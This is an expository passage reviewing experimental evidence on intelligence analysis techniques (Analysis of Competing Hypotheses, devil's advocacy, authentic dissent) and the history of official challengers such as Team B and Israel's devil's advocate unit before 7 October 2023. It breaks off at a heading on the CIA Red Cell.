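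This experiment also included two cues that always went together, so the second added no information. ACH users tended to rate them as two independent pieces of evidence. This mistake can lead to large errors. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely and a report is three times as probable under the first as under the second. The report raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 75%, but an analyst who counts it twice triples the odds again and arrives at 90%. The tendency to double-count became stronger when the researchers made the repetition more obvious. Karvetski and Mandel suspect that the row-by-row format encourages people to copy a pattern of ratings from one row to the next.

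Participants in both that experiment and the British trial could treat the evidence as perfectly accurate, which real analysts seldom can. Karvetski and Mandel's own experiment, with 227 Canadian graduates recruited online, used unreliable evidence. Participants judged whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. A background check described one of these possibilities as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants each made a claim. Each informant had a grade of the kind NATO intelligence staff use. A1 means a completely reliable source with a completely credible claim, and F3 means nobody can judge the source's reliability and the claim is possibly true.

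Before seeing the cases, participants put a probability on each of these labels. The researchers could then work out what each person should conclude from their own figures. For instance, someone might take "likely" to mean 75%, and expect an F3 informant to be right 55% of the time and an A1 informant 95% of the time. If the background check and the F3 informant point to a street artist, and the A1 informant to a gang member, Bayes' rule gives:

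odds of street artist = (75 ÷ 25) × (55 ÷ 45) × (5 ÷ 95) ≈ 0.19

That is a probability of 16%, so this person should be 84% confident that the suspect is a gang member.

Half a dozen coherence checks showed no advantage for ACH. With or without it, participants' probabilities differed by about 31 percentage points from those their own figures implied, and their average probabilities for the two hypotheses added up to between 112% and 124%, depending on the case. About a quarter of the time, participants named the hypothesis they had just rated as less likely.

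Answers were slightly less consistent with ACH than without it. The six cases formed three pairs, identical except that the two hypotheses were swapped, so a consistent person would give matching answers within each pair. The answers differed by 22 points on average with ACH and by 18 without it. This gap is small and on the border of statistical significance (p = .05), but it runs against the claim that a fixed procedure makes analysts more consistent.

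The ACH users also gave weight to evidence they considered worthless. When they judged a report as likely to be false as true, it still shifted their ratings about a third as far as a perfectly reliable report would. Three worthless reports could therefore nearly cancel out one excellent report on the other side. The control group may have made the same error, but there is no way to tell because the researchers did not ask it to rate the evidence this way.

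With two groups of roughly equal size, a sample of 227 has about a 95% chance of detecting a medium effect, compared with about 40% for the British trial. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a brief introduction to ACH does not make people much more coherent on small problems. It is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because the cases had no correct answers.

### Whether there was a bias to correct

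Two further experiments tested for the bias that ACH is meant to reduce. Martha Whitesmith (2019) gave an intelligence scenario to seven people from British intelligence and 39 staff and students at King's College London. ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people read the evidence.

Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a criminal case that pointed to a suspect's guilt and let them choose what further evidence to collect. One group learned ACH, and the other received only some information about cognitive bias. Both groups asked more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, and gave more importance to the evidence in his favour. ACH made no difference to how guilty they thought he was. Only about a third of the students who had learned ACH said they had used its matrix. Because the control group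 had hardly any bias, the experiment could not show whether ACH would help people who are biased.

Professional analysts may not have much of this bias either. In a more recent study, 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets with no ACH training chose between two hypotheses using tables that marked each of 12 items as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The researchers designed the tables so that a person's choices would show which items they counted. About 66% weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% counted only the evidence in favour, and 15% counted only the evidence against, as ACH teaches. When the researchers lowered the credibility of some of the evidence, nearly everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer, but only three of the nine people who counted just the evidence against did. Nine is a small sample, and these people were not assigned to that strategy, but the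 result does not support the idea that counting only contrary evidence makes an analyst more careful.

This does not show that analysts are free of confirmation bias. The Dutch tables showed whether each item supported or contradicted a hypothesis, so a favourite hypothesis had little chance to affect how analysts read the evidence. In the USS Iowa experiment, participants had to make that judgement themselves, and the experienced analysts showed the bias about half as strongly as the novices (correlations of .23 and .47). They gave more weight to evidence that agreed with them, but rarely mistook contrary evidence for support.

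The same researchers tested the layout of the matrix by itself on 161 staff and students at a British university. Some saw the hypotheses as columns, as in ACH, some saw them as rows, and some read the same information as text. People who saw the hypotheses as rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence. The standard ACH layout had no such advantage. Rows may help because people read across the page and can take in all the evidence on one hypothesis at once. The experiment tested a single choice between two hypotheses and needs repeating before anyone redesigns the matrix, but it suggests that putting evidence in a table does not guarantee that people will use it well.

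### Why the reviews disagree

Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reached the most favourable verdict on ACH. He examined a random sample of more than 2,000 studies for evidence on 12 structured techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. He published the evaluation as an article in 2017. By contrast, a critical review that Mandel co-wrote in 2024, covering seven articles on six experiments, found that ACH had little or no overall benefit and might do harm, although some parts of the technique might be useful. The reviewers advised agencies not to make ACH or training in it compulsory.

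The disagreement is partly due to timing. Coulthart finished his dissertation in 2015, before the British trial and every experiment described above except Folker's and the one on the USS Iowa. Those two had mixed results, so his verdict probably rested largely on research into parts of ACH, such as weighing the quality of evidence, and less on tests of the whole procedure. Even if the parts work, the whole procedure may not improve conclusions. The British analysts who used ACH were much better at telling which cues were useful, but their conclusions were no more accurate.

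Coulthart's detailed findings are also closer to the critics' position than his verdict suggests. He found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students in intelligence studies had a similar result. These findings support ACH's requirement that analysts assess the evidence, but count against its rule that they ignore evidence in a hypothesis's favour. An agency could accept both reviews by keeping the matrix and dropping the scoring rule.

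The critical review also has limits. A reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024) list 685 participants across its six experiments, of whom only 69 are identified as having worked in intelligence. Folker's experiment, the most favourable to ACH, is not on the list, but its result was good on one problem and neutral on another, so it would hardly have changed the conclusion. Mandel was also an author of four of the seven articles under review, but the other three came from separate teams and found no overall benefit either.

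Another objection in the notes is that Heuer's book has influenced analysts' training for decades, so analysts in a control group may already have absorbed its main lessons. The experiments cannot fully rule this out, and the British trial gives it some support, because most analysts who had not yet taken the class drew a matrix anyway. If the objection is right, the experiments underestimate what Heuer's ideas have done for the profession, although they may still accurately measure the value of another half-day of training. The explanation fits the Canadian graduates less well, who had no obvious reason to know Heuer's work and gained nothing from ACH.

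A 2023 review agreed with the critics about ACH and with Coulthart about brainstorming and devil's advocacy. However, the evidence for brainstorming supports a different procedure from the group discussion that agencies normally mean by the word. In experiments, people usually produce more ideas when they work separately and pool the results than when they talk in a group, and Coulthart likewise found that meeting face to face made people less creative. The experiments on devil's advocacy conflict, and Artner and colleagues interpreted them less favourably than either review did.

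### How far the experiments resemble intelligence work

Defenders of structured techniques have a serious objection, which is that these experiments differ from real analytic work. Analysts spend weeks on a question, know the region, argue with colleagues and have to think of the hypotheses themselves. Participants in the USS Iowa experiment received everything by email and finished within two hours. The Canadian graduates learned ACH from one slide and some on-screen instructions. In nearly all the experiments people worked alone, whereas Artner and colleagues note that structured techniques are meant to help groups work together.

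The complaint about artificial tasks is weaker now that the tasks are more realistic. The USS Iowa case had 60 items of real and conflicting evidence, and the graffiti cases had unreliable informants, but ACH showed no clear benefit in either. Like the British trial, however, both gave participants the hypotheses, so neither could show whether ACH helps analysts think of new ones.

The objection that training was too brief is fair for the experiment that used a single slide, but weaker for the British trial, which used a half-day class. Long practice might make analysts better at ACH, but no experiment described here followed people long enough to find out.

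The point about groups is the hardest to dismiss because there is so little evidence either way. Researchers who tried a shared, computer-based version of ACH in an intelligence class concluded that it could reduce confirmation bias, but also found that working together could reduce or worsen the bias, depending on which biases the members brought with them. A team that starts out in agreement may fill in the matrix to match. Any benefit to groups may therefore depend more on who is in the group than on the technique.

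Another defence is that accuracy is the wrong test. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the techniques are valuable because they let a commander see the assumptions, indicators and rejected alternatives behind an assessment and judge how robust it is. Researchers could test this claim by giving readers a flawed analysis with or without a matrix and counting how many find the flaw, but none of the experiments above did this. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since nine of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that did not match their own matrix.

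Artner and colleagues' small review of 63 finished intelligence products provides the best evidence on breadth and transparency in real work. Of those products, 18 openly used a structured technique.

| Products | Number read | Number using a technique | Main techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Alternative scenarios (3), assumptions check (1), two teams arguing rival cases (1), indicators (1) |
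| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Alternative scenarios (2), "what if" exercise (1), indicators (1) |
| DIA and CIA papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Alternative scenarios (5), brainstorming (1), indicators (1), historical analogies (1) |

ACH does not appear in the table. Some analysts may have used it in their research without mentioning it, but Artner and colleagues thought hidden use of techniques unlikely for most of the CIA papers, because almost all of them included a note on their methods. All 18 products were mainly about how events might develop, whereas ACH experiments have mostly concerned facts, such as which tribe a prisoner belongs to or what caused an explosion. The review is therefore evidence about scenarios and indicators, and it cannot offset ACH's poor results.

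Even for the other techniques, the finding that these products considered a wider range of outcomes is less impressive than it sounds, because 10 of the 18 used alternative scenarios, which cover several outcomes by design. The comparison with papers that used no technique is more interesting. Most of the CIA assessments in that group predicted only that present trends would continue and left the assumptions behind that prediction unexamined, although discussing alternatives requires no formal technique.

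The record on transparency was mixed. One CIA paper identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, set out the evidence for and against each, and explained what would follow if it were wrong. This is what Gustafson has in mind. But most of the scenario papers did not explain where their scenarios came from, and many gave no concrete signs for telling which scenario was unfolding. The reviewers knew which papers had used a technique when they judged them, and they did not check whether any had turned out to be right.

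Agencies' heavy spending on training is poor evidence that the techniques are valuable. Defenders argue that agencies would hardly have spent so much if analysts found the techniques useless, but a third of the 80 analysts Coulthart surveyed at one US agency said they never used them. Analysts with more training in the techniques were more likely to use them, and so, to a lesser extent, were those who thought them valuable. Time pressure had no detectable connection with use, despite the common complaint that the techniques are too slow. Analysts may cite lack of time when the real reason is that they weren't trained or doubt the techniques work, although a survey this small could easily miss a modest effect of deadlines.

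Artner and colleagues proposed an experiment that would meet the defenders' main objection. Groups of working analysts would tackle a problem using a given technique, and similar groups would tackle the same problem without it. They also wanted a much larger review of finished intelligence, including cases where the truth later came out. The US intelligence community did not fund a continuation of their pilot.

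## Experiments on devil's advocacy and genuine dissent

Coulthart's review counted devil's advocacy among the three best-supported structured techniques. Governments have appointed official devil's advocates, and researchers have tried AI models in the role, but most controlled experiments come from management research and social psychology. Management researchers mostly compared an assigned critic with no critic, and usually found the critic helped. Social psychologists compared an assigned critic with someone who really disagreed, and found the real dissenter helped more.

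### Three ways to present a plan

In a typical management experiment, participants read about a company facing a decision and receive advice in one of three forms. In the "expert" approach, they get only a staff expert's analysis and proposal. Schwenk (1984) treats this as the traditional approach in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*. In devil's advocacy, they get the same plan and a critique of it. In dialectical inquiry, they get the plan and a rival plan based on opposing assumptions. For example, if the expert wants to build a factory abroad because demand there is growing, a devil's advocate would only attack the demand forecast, while a dialectical inquiry would also include a case for expanding at home.

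In some experiments, individuals read these documents. In others, groups write the plans and critiques themselves and are usually compared with consensus groups, which talk until they agree. The group experiments are closer to what an agency does when it appoints an advocate.

### Better decisions, according to raters

In the best-known group experiment, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus, and found that groups using either technique made better strategic decisions. In a follow-up, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) compared each group's recommendations and assumptions with those of its individual members. Groups using either technique did significantly better than their members' average, but consensus groups did not.

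Charles Schwenk pooled the results of many such experiments in two meta-analyses. In the first, *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989), he tried to settle a dispute about which of the two techniques was better, and came to different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. According to a summary by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found in the second, published in 1990, that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

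"Better" has two meanings in this literature. In some experiments, it meant closer to a known correct answer. Schwenk and Cosier (1980), in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, measured how well people made predictions. Much of the early research used tasks in which people predict an outcome from several imperfect cues, as one might predict a firm's sales from its prices and advertising. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, called the findings from these and other tasks equivocal and argued that features of the tasks had biased the findings.

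A business case has no known correct answer, so raters have to judge the quality of a group's recommendation. Their ratings are informative because experienced raters can recognise a careless plan. But a group that has just heard a critique will probably mention more risks and alternatives, and raters may reward this even if the plan would do no better in practice. The favourable results for groups are therefore evidence that devil's advocacy makes analysis more thorough, and weaker evidence that it makes conclusions more accurate.

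The evidence on whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better is mixed. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or an expert's plan. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, an experiment with 25 groups by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. Two business-game experiments in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) favoured dialectical inquiry over both devil's advocacy and consensus. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies spanning fifty years and found that experiments favoured devil's advocacy while case studies in organisations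 supported dialectical inquiry. He notes that the organisations had leaders managing the process and the experimental groups did not. Case studies also usually lack a comparison group, so they are weaker evidence that a technique caused an improvement.

### The same arguments from an assigned critic and a real dissenter

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-play could reproduce the effects of real disagreement. She and her colleagues published two experiments on the question in 2001, and she describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

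In the first study, participants considered how much compensation to award for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. They sat in fours at a table divided by partitions and communicated only by computer. They chose from eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000", and everyone privately favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant saw from the other three were scripted. Two of the others always agreed with her. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued for high compensation as his own opinion, or made the same argument after the experimenter asked him to play devil's advocate.

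Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent listed the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position than the authentic-dissent group did, and seemed to be rehearsing their existing view.

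Nemeth concludes that devil's advocacy appears to do the reverse of what its users intend. The comparison she describes supports a weaker claim, that an advocate prompts more one-sided thinking than a real dissenter does. Showing that an advocate makes people more one-sided than they would otherwise be requires a comparison with the group that heard no dissent. Also, because there is no correct award for pain and suffering, the experiment could measure how balanced people's thinking was but not whether it led them to a better answer.

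The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a devil's advocate would work better if people knew her real opinion. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed identical objections in every condition. She was either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view nobody knew, one known to disagree with what she was arguing, or one known to believe it. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could.

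Authentic dissent led to more solutions and to higher scores on a measure that combined their quantity and quality. Results did not differ among the three kinds of advocate. One of the advocates made the same arguments as the authentic dissenter, and everyone knew that both believed them. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play the role, and that was enough to remove the benefit.

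### The search for evidence and losing investments

Scripts keep the arguments identical, but they remove most of what happens in a real discussion. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, had 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations talk in groups of three. Each person first chose one of the alternatives alone. The researchers then formed some groups whose members all agreed and others that were split two to one, and had some groups of each kind use devil's advocacy.

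The study measured how strongly groups preferred further information that supported their favoured alternative. This is confirmation bias in gathering evidence, which matters to an intelligence agency deciding what to collect next. Genuine dissent reduced the bias more than devil's advocacy did. The groups' confidence explained an important part of the result, since people who feel sure of an answer see little reason to look for evidence against it. According to a later summary by Coffeng, van Steenbergen and their co-authors, devil's advocacy lowered confidence only slightly, and the drop could have been due to chance, which may be why it reduced the bias less.

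A second experiment with the same basic design gave a more encouraging result for devil's advocates. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Participants said how they would divide money between two alternatives, and the researchers again formed groups of three that agreed or disagreed, with or without an assigned advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate, so the two may work better together than either does alone. However, escalating less is not always the better decision, because an investment that has lost money may still be the best one available.

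### When each member holds a different clue

Most tests of devil's advocacy gave every member of a group the same information. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) point out in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* that an advocate could improve such a group's decision merely by making each person think harder about facts they already had. Analysts with different sources also need to combine what each of them knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks in which each member's information points to a wrong answer and only the combined information reveals the right one. Researchers can therefore score decisions as correct or incorrect without a rater.

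In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for each rival, so C looked worse than the others until the group put its information together. The researchers first asked each student which candidate they preferred, then used the answers to form the groups.

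| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one of them preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The groups in the second row did better even though every member was wrong at the start. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. The groups that disagreed also brought out more facts about C while arguing about their favourites. It made no difference whether the split was two-to-one or all three members wanted different candidates.

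The difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant (p = .044). If one more unanimous group had chosen C, the p-value would have been about .11. An earlier hidden-profile experiment found no benefit from disagreement, although its groups often lacked the intended pattern of preferences. The benefit of having a member who preferred the right candidate is much better supported (p = .001). Real dissent seems to help even when it is mistaken, but it helps much more when the dissenter is right.

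Assigned advocates have done worse on these tasks. In the experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues, 28 groups of three worked through four decisions, the first three of them hidden profiles. Half the groups used a version of dialectical inquiry in which each member argued for each of the three options in turn, for three minutes at a time. These groups mentioned 44% of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38% in free discussion, and their percentage rose with practice, from 37% in the first task to 49% in the last.

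Their decisions were no better. Across both kinds of group, only 7% of the hidden-profile decisions were correct, and no group found the right answer unless at least one member had preferred it from the start. In 74 of 81 cases the group chose what most or all of its members had wanted before the discussion. With so few groups, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement in decisions. It also used an unusually difficult version of the task, in which most groups began with unanimous support for the worst option.

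Experienced decision-makers did not do much better. Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Some groups had each member represent one candidate, chosen by lot. Others filled in a table with competencies as rows and candidates as columns, much like an ACH matrix. Three of the 21 groups that used one of these procedures and reached a decision chose the best candidate, compared with five of 21 that used neither, although the procedures did make people feel that they had weighed the pros and cons more carefully (an average of 6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.4). The sample was small, and the procedure a group used depended on which meeting its members attended.

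The one favourable result comes from *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013), which found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion but also had more personal friction. Coffeng and colleagues describe the improvement as small and confined to a subset of 25 groups. Waddell and colleagues suggest that it might shrink on harder hidden profiles.

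People probably fail to use facts that have already been shared because they favor those that support their initial preference. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt first gave people partial, misleading information about the candidates, then a transcript of a discussion that included every fact. Most still chose the wrong candidate. They judged facts that fitted their first choice to be more credible and more important than facts that did not. A procedure that gets people to disclose what they know may therefore not change their colleagues' minds.

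### Why real dissent might work better

Researchers have several possible explanations for the advantage of authentic dissent, and most experiments test them only in combination.

One explanation is that listeners discount an argument they think is insincere. This can be rational. Suppose a colleague objects to 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. Her objection is four times as likely if the plan is bad, so it raises the chance that the plan is bad from 50% to 80%. A devil's advocate has to object to every plan, so his objection alone is no evidence that the plan is bad, and listeners can judge only the content of his arguments.

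In the experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, an advocate who was known to believe her case still did less well than an authentic dissenter, so doubts about an advocate's sincerity do not seem to be the whole explanation. Nemeth suggests that volunteering an unpopular view shows courage and conviction, which playing a role does not, and that people engage differently with a role-player because they cannot hope to change the role-player's mind. Both ideas are plausible, but she offers them as interpretations after the fact, and the experiment did not test one against the other. It did isolate the effect of assigning the role, because the advocate and the dissenter used the same words and were known to hold the same beliefs.

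Private information may also explain why real dissent works better than devil's advocacy. People who really disagree often do so because they know something that others don't, while an advocate chosen from the majority may have nothing new to say. This can't explain the results of the scripted experiments, where the dissenter and the advocate made identical arguments. But it could account for much of the advantage of real dissent in the experiments with free discussion, where dissenters chose their own arguments. The pilot experiment shows that private information is not enough without disagreement, since the unanimous groups had as much of it as the others and rarely used it well. But that experiment had no assigned advocates, so it cannot show how much sincerity contributed.

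Finally, dissent may show people that they are allowed to disagree. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenge "liberates people" even if the challenger is wrong. An official advocate might have this effect too, since appointing one shows everyone that the leader wants objections. But permission alone cannot explain the results of Nemeth's second experiment, because the experimenter openly asked for dissent in the conditions that did worse. Her first experiment could hardly test the idea, because the other members' messages were scripted and nobody else could be emboldened to speak.

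Escalation fell when groups had both a real minority and an advocate, which fits the idea of permission because the formal role may have made it easier for the minority to speak. It also fits the simpler explanation that two sources of criticism are better than one. A more direct test of permission would encourage disagreement without giving anyone a role. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment of roughly this kind, in which groups with a norm of critical discussion made better decisions on hidden profiles.

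### How an advocate can help and still fall short

The two bodies of research appear to conflict mainly because they use different comparisons. An assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a real dissenter. Greitemeyer and colleagues even list the experiment with 201 employees and managers, which favoured real dissent, among the successes of techniques like devil's advocacy.

The tasks also differ. When everyone has the same facts, the common failure is to accept a plan without examining it, and anyone who can list its weaknesses will help, even if they don't believe in them. In a hidden profile, people also have to give up a preference because of facts they hear from someone else. Assigned roles have mostly brought out more facts without getting people to give up their preferences, and real dissent did best when someone already supported the right answer.

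Real dissent has practical drawbacks. A manager can compose a group for disagreement only if she knows the members' views in advance and is free to choose who takes part, and dissenters help only if they speak up. Disagreement can also become destructive, and De Dreu and Weingart report that its benefits quickly break down as conflict intensifies. If everyone in an office already agrees, the choice may be between an assigned critic and no critic. The management experiments give some reason to prefer the critic, but much less reason to think a plan is correct once it has survived the critic's objections.

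## Red cells, Team B and other official challengers in intelligence agencies

In the experiments on devil's advocacy, the critic's role ended with the session. Intelligence agencies have also tried to make it an official job, with security clearances and sometimes a permanent staff. The best-known attempts began after the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, which both American and Israeli intelligence failed to foresee.

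### Colby's proposal, 1973–75

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. In that day's bulletin, the CIA judged that neither side seemed bent on starting a war. As Director of Central Intelligence, William Colby had run the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies for a month. He accepted that the agencies' main failure was in interpreting the facts rather than finding them, and he told Henry Kissinger that analysis needed "an automatic challenge" to the consensus.

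His deputy, General Daniel Graham, soon had a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Colby's staff then spent most of 1974 studying how to make the role permanent. They interviewed current and former managers, who raised several objections:

- The role was artificial. Everyone would know that the advocate was acting, and this would push him towards ever more extreme positions.
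- Many papers had deadlines too short for a formal challenge.
- Policymakers would not know what to do with a second opinion that the agencies themselves did not believe.
- Good managers already questioned their analysts' drafts, and early questioning worked better than a late attack by an outsider.

Nemeth's experiments later gave the first objection some support. But most of the interviewees were people whose work a challenger would criticise. According to the staff study, the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have a real effect.

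Officials also disagreed about what a challenger needed to know. George Carver, who supervised the senior officers responsible for the agencies' joint estimates, thought the proposal showed too little confidence in the analysts' expertise. Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, thought expertise was part of the problem. He wanted someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions and did not read all the current reporting.

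The compromise that reached Colby in February 1975 reserved devil's advocates for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. The advocate would be a senior officer who followed the paper from start to finish and, in the most serious cases, reported to the director. The holder of Carver's post would decide when to appoint one, and Carver opposed the scheme. No known record shows that Colby acted on the compromise.

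### Team A and Team B, 1976

The next challenge came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, which believed that the agencies' joint estimates understated the progress of Soviet nuclear weapons. The board had some reason for suspicion. The 1964 estimate forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by the former official Raymond Garthoff. In 1975 the board asked for a rival analysis. Colby put it off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

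The main official review is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Board members helped choose the outsiders, who formed three B Teams to study missile accuracy, air defence and Soviet objectives. The A Team was made up of the agency analysts already writing that year's estimate. The B Teams saw the same secret data and formally debated the A Team, but could not change the estimate themselves.

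The name "Team B" usually refers to the group on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. In its report, excerpted in *From the Archives* (2025), published by the think tank NIPP, the group described its task as determining "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates implied. That is an advocate's task, since people can make a good case for many false claims. The Senate committee concluded that the team represented only one segment of opinion and that its composition had predetermined the outcome. The agencies also sent relatively junior specialists to debate eminent opponents. The committee still considered outside criticism legitimate and recommended more of it, from panels with a broader range of views.

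The committee did not judge whose estimates were right. Garthoff, who had disputed the alarming view of Soviet aims in the 1970s, later concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the real figure was 235. It also expected a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It was alarmed that US intelligence had found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines. Analysts have to allow for concealment, but a team that sees danger in both evidence and its absence can hardly discover that it is wrong.

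Evidence about Soviet intentions supports the same conclusion. In interviews published in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former Soviet officials described a high command that expected nuclear war to be catastrophic, contrary to what Pipes had argued. Such recollections could be self-serving, but Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked them against Soviet archives and found a missile programme designed mainly to survive an attack and retaliate.

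Podvig's figures also complicate the committee's verdict on the two technical teams, which it praised for their constructive exchanges with the agencies. Before 1976, the agencies put the typical miss of the new Soviet missiles at about 470 metres, meaning that half the warheads would land within that distance of the target. After the B Team challenge, they generally assumed about 400 metres. Soviet records give 650 to 700 metres, so the revision moved the estimate further from the truth. The error matters because a warhead's ability to destroy a hardened silo falls roughly with the square of the miss distance:

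overstatement of the threat to a silo ≈ (true miss distance ÷ estimated miss distance)²

For a missile with a true miss distance of 700 metres, the old estimate overstated the threat by a factor of 2.2 and the new one by a factor of 3.1, so the exchange between experts made the judgement worse even though it was courteous and well informed.

It is less clear that the B Teams caused the change. Garthoff attributes such revisions to new evidence and calls the exercise's direct effect on the estimates small. The Senate committee also rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees". The political effect may have been larger. Someone leaked the team's conclusions to the press, and similar claims became central to the argument that American missiles would soon be vulnerable to a surprise attack.

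The official estimates of the period also tended to exaggerate the Soviet threat, so Team B was wrong to argue that they understated it. Better dissent already existed within the ordinary process, from State Department analysts who had not been assigned to disagree. In the 1976 estimate, they argued that the Soviet Union was building vigorously to avoid falling behind, and doubted that its leaders expected to gain a decisive advantage.

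### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel created the kind of permanent challenger that the CIA's managers had resisted. Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas* dates the unit to 1974, after an official inquiry into the previous year's surprise attack. It is part of military intelligence, and its job is to check and contradict other branches' assessments. Its nickname, Ifcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true."

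Three writers with access to internal documents published a history of the unit in 2023. According to a review of their book, INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, the unit's effectiveness has depended heavily on whether the chief of military intelligence trusts its head. Its constant criticism strains relations with the analysts, who may then stop including the unit in their discussions. Its small staff also cannot read everything the analysts read. One chief of military intelligence, Tamir Hayman, decided to make the unit a civilian body. Attempts to set up similar units in Israel's other main intelligence services were less successful.

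By 2023 the unit was weak. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* describes it as reduced to a handful of people. Bar (2024) adds in *7 October* that the army had lowered the unit commander's rank and that the unit had lost its relevance.

Its head nevertheless challenged the prevailing view shortly before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that he circulated written warnings on 21 and 26 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He made the same argument at an annual strategy session on the 26th and to the chief of military intelligence on the 27th. He said the notes went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government.

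This account comes from a letter that the officer wrote in December, after the attack had proved him right. Even if the account is accurate, he predicted a confrontation, and his reported argument did not describe thousands of fighters crossing the border. According to The Jerusalem Post, the army's investigations found that the main failure was never seriously considering a mass invasion. Israel had missed three occasions in 2022 and 2023 when Hamas came close to launching one. If the government had believed the unit, it might have prepared for rocket fire and still left the border thinly defended.

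The more specific warning came from a non-commissioned officer known as "V" in the signals intelligence Unit 8200, who wrote to senior intelligence officers that Hamas's attack plan was no longer only on paper. IDA, a US defence research institute, quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to V's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." Kempinski (2026), in *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7*, reported that the army's chief of staff honoured V in October 2026.

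V was an authentic dissenter with detailed evidence, and senior officers still did not act, so the official advocate's apparent insincerity cannot fully explain the failure. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) attributes much of the failure to political leaders, whose priorities affect whether they question, discount or ignore warnings. A challenge unit can present an argument to such leaders but cannot make them willing to consider it.

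### The CIA Red Cell

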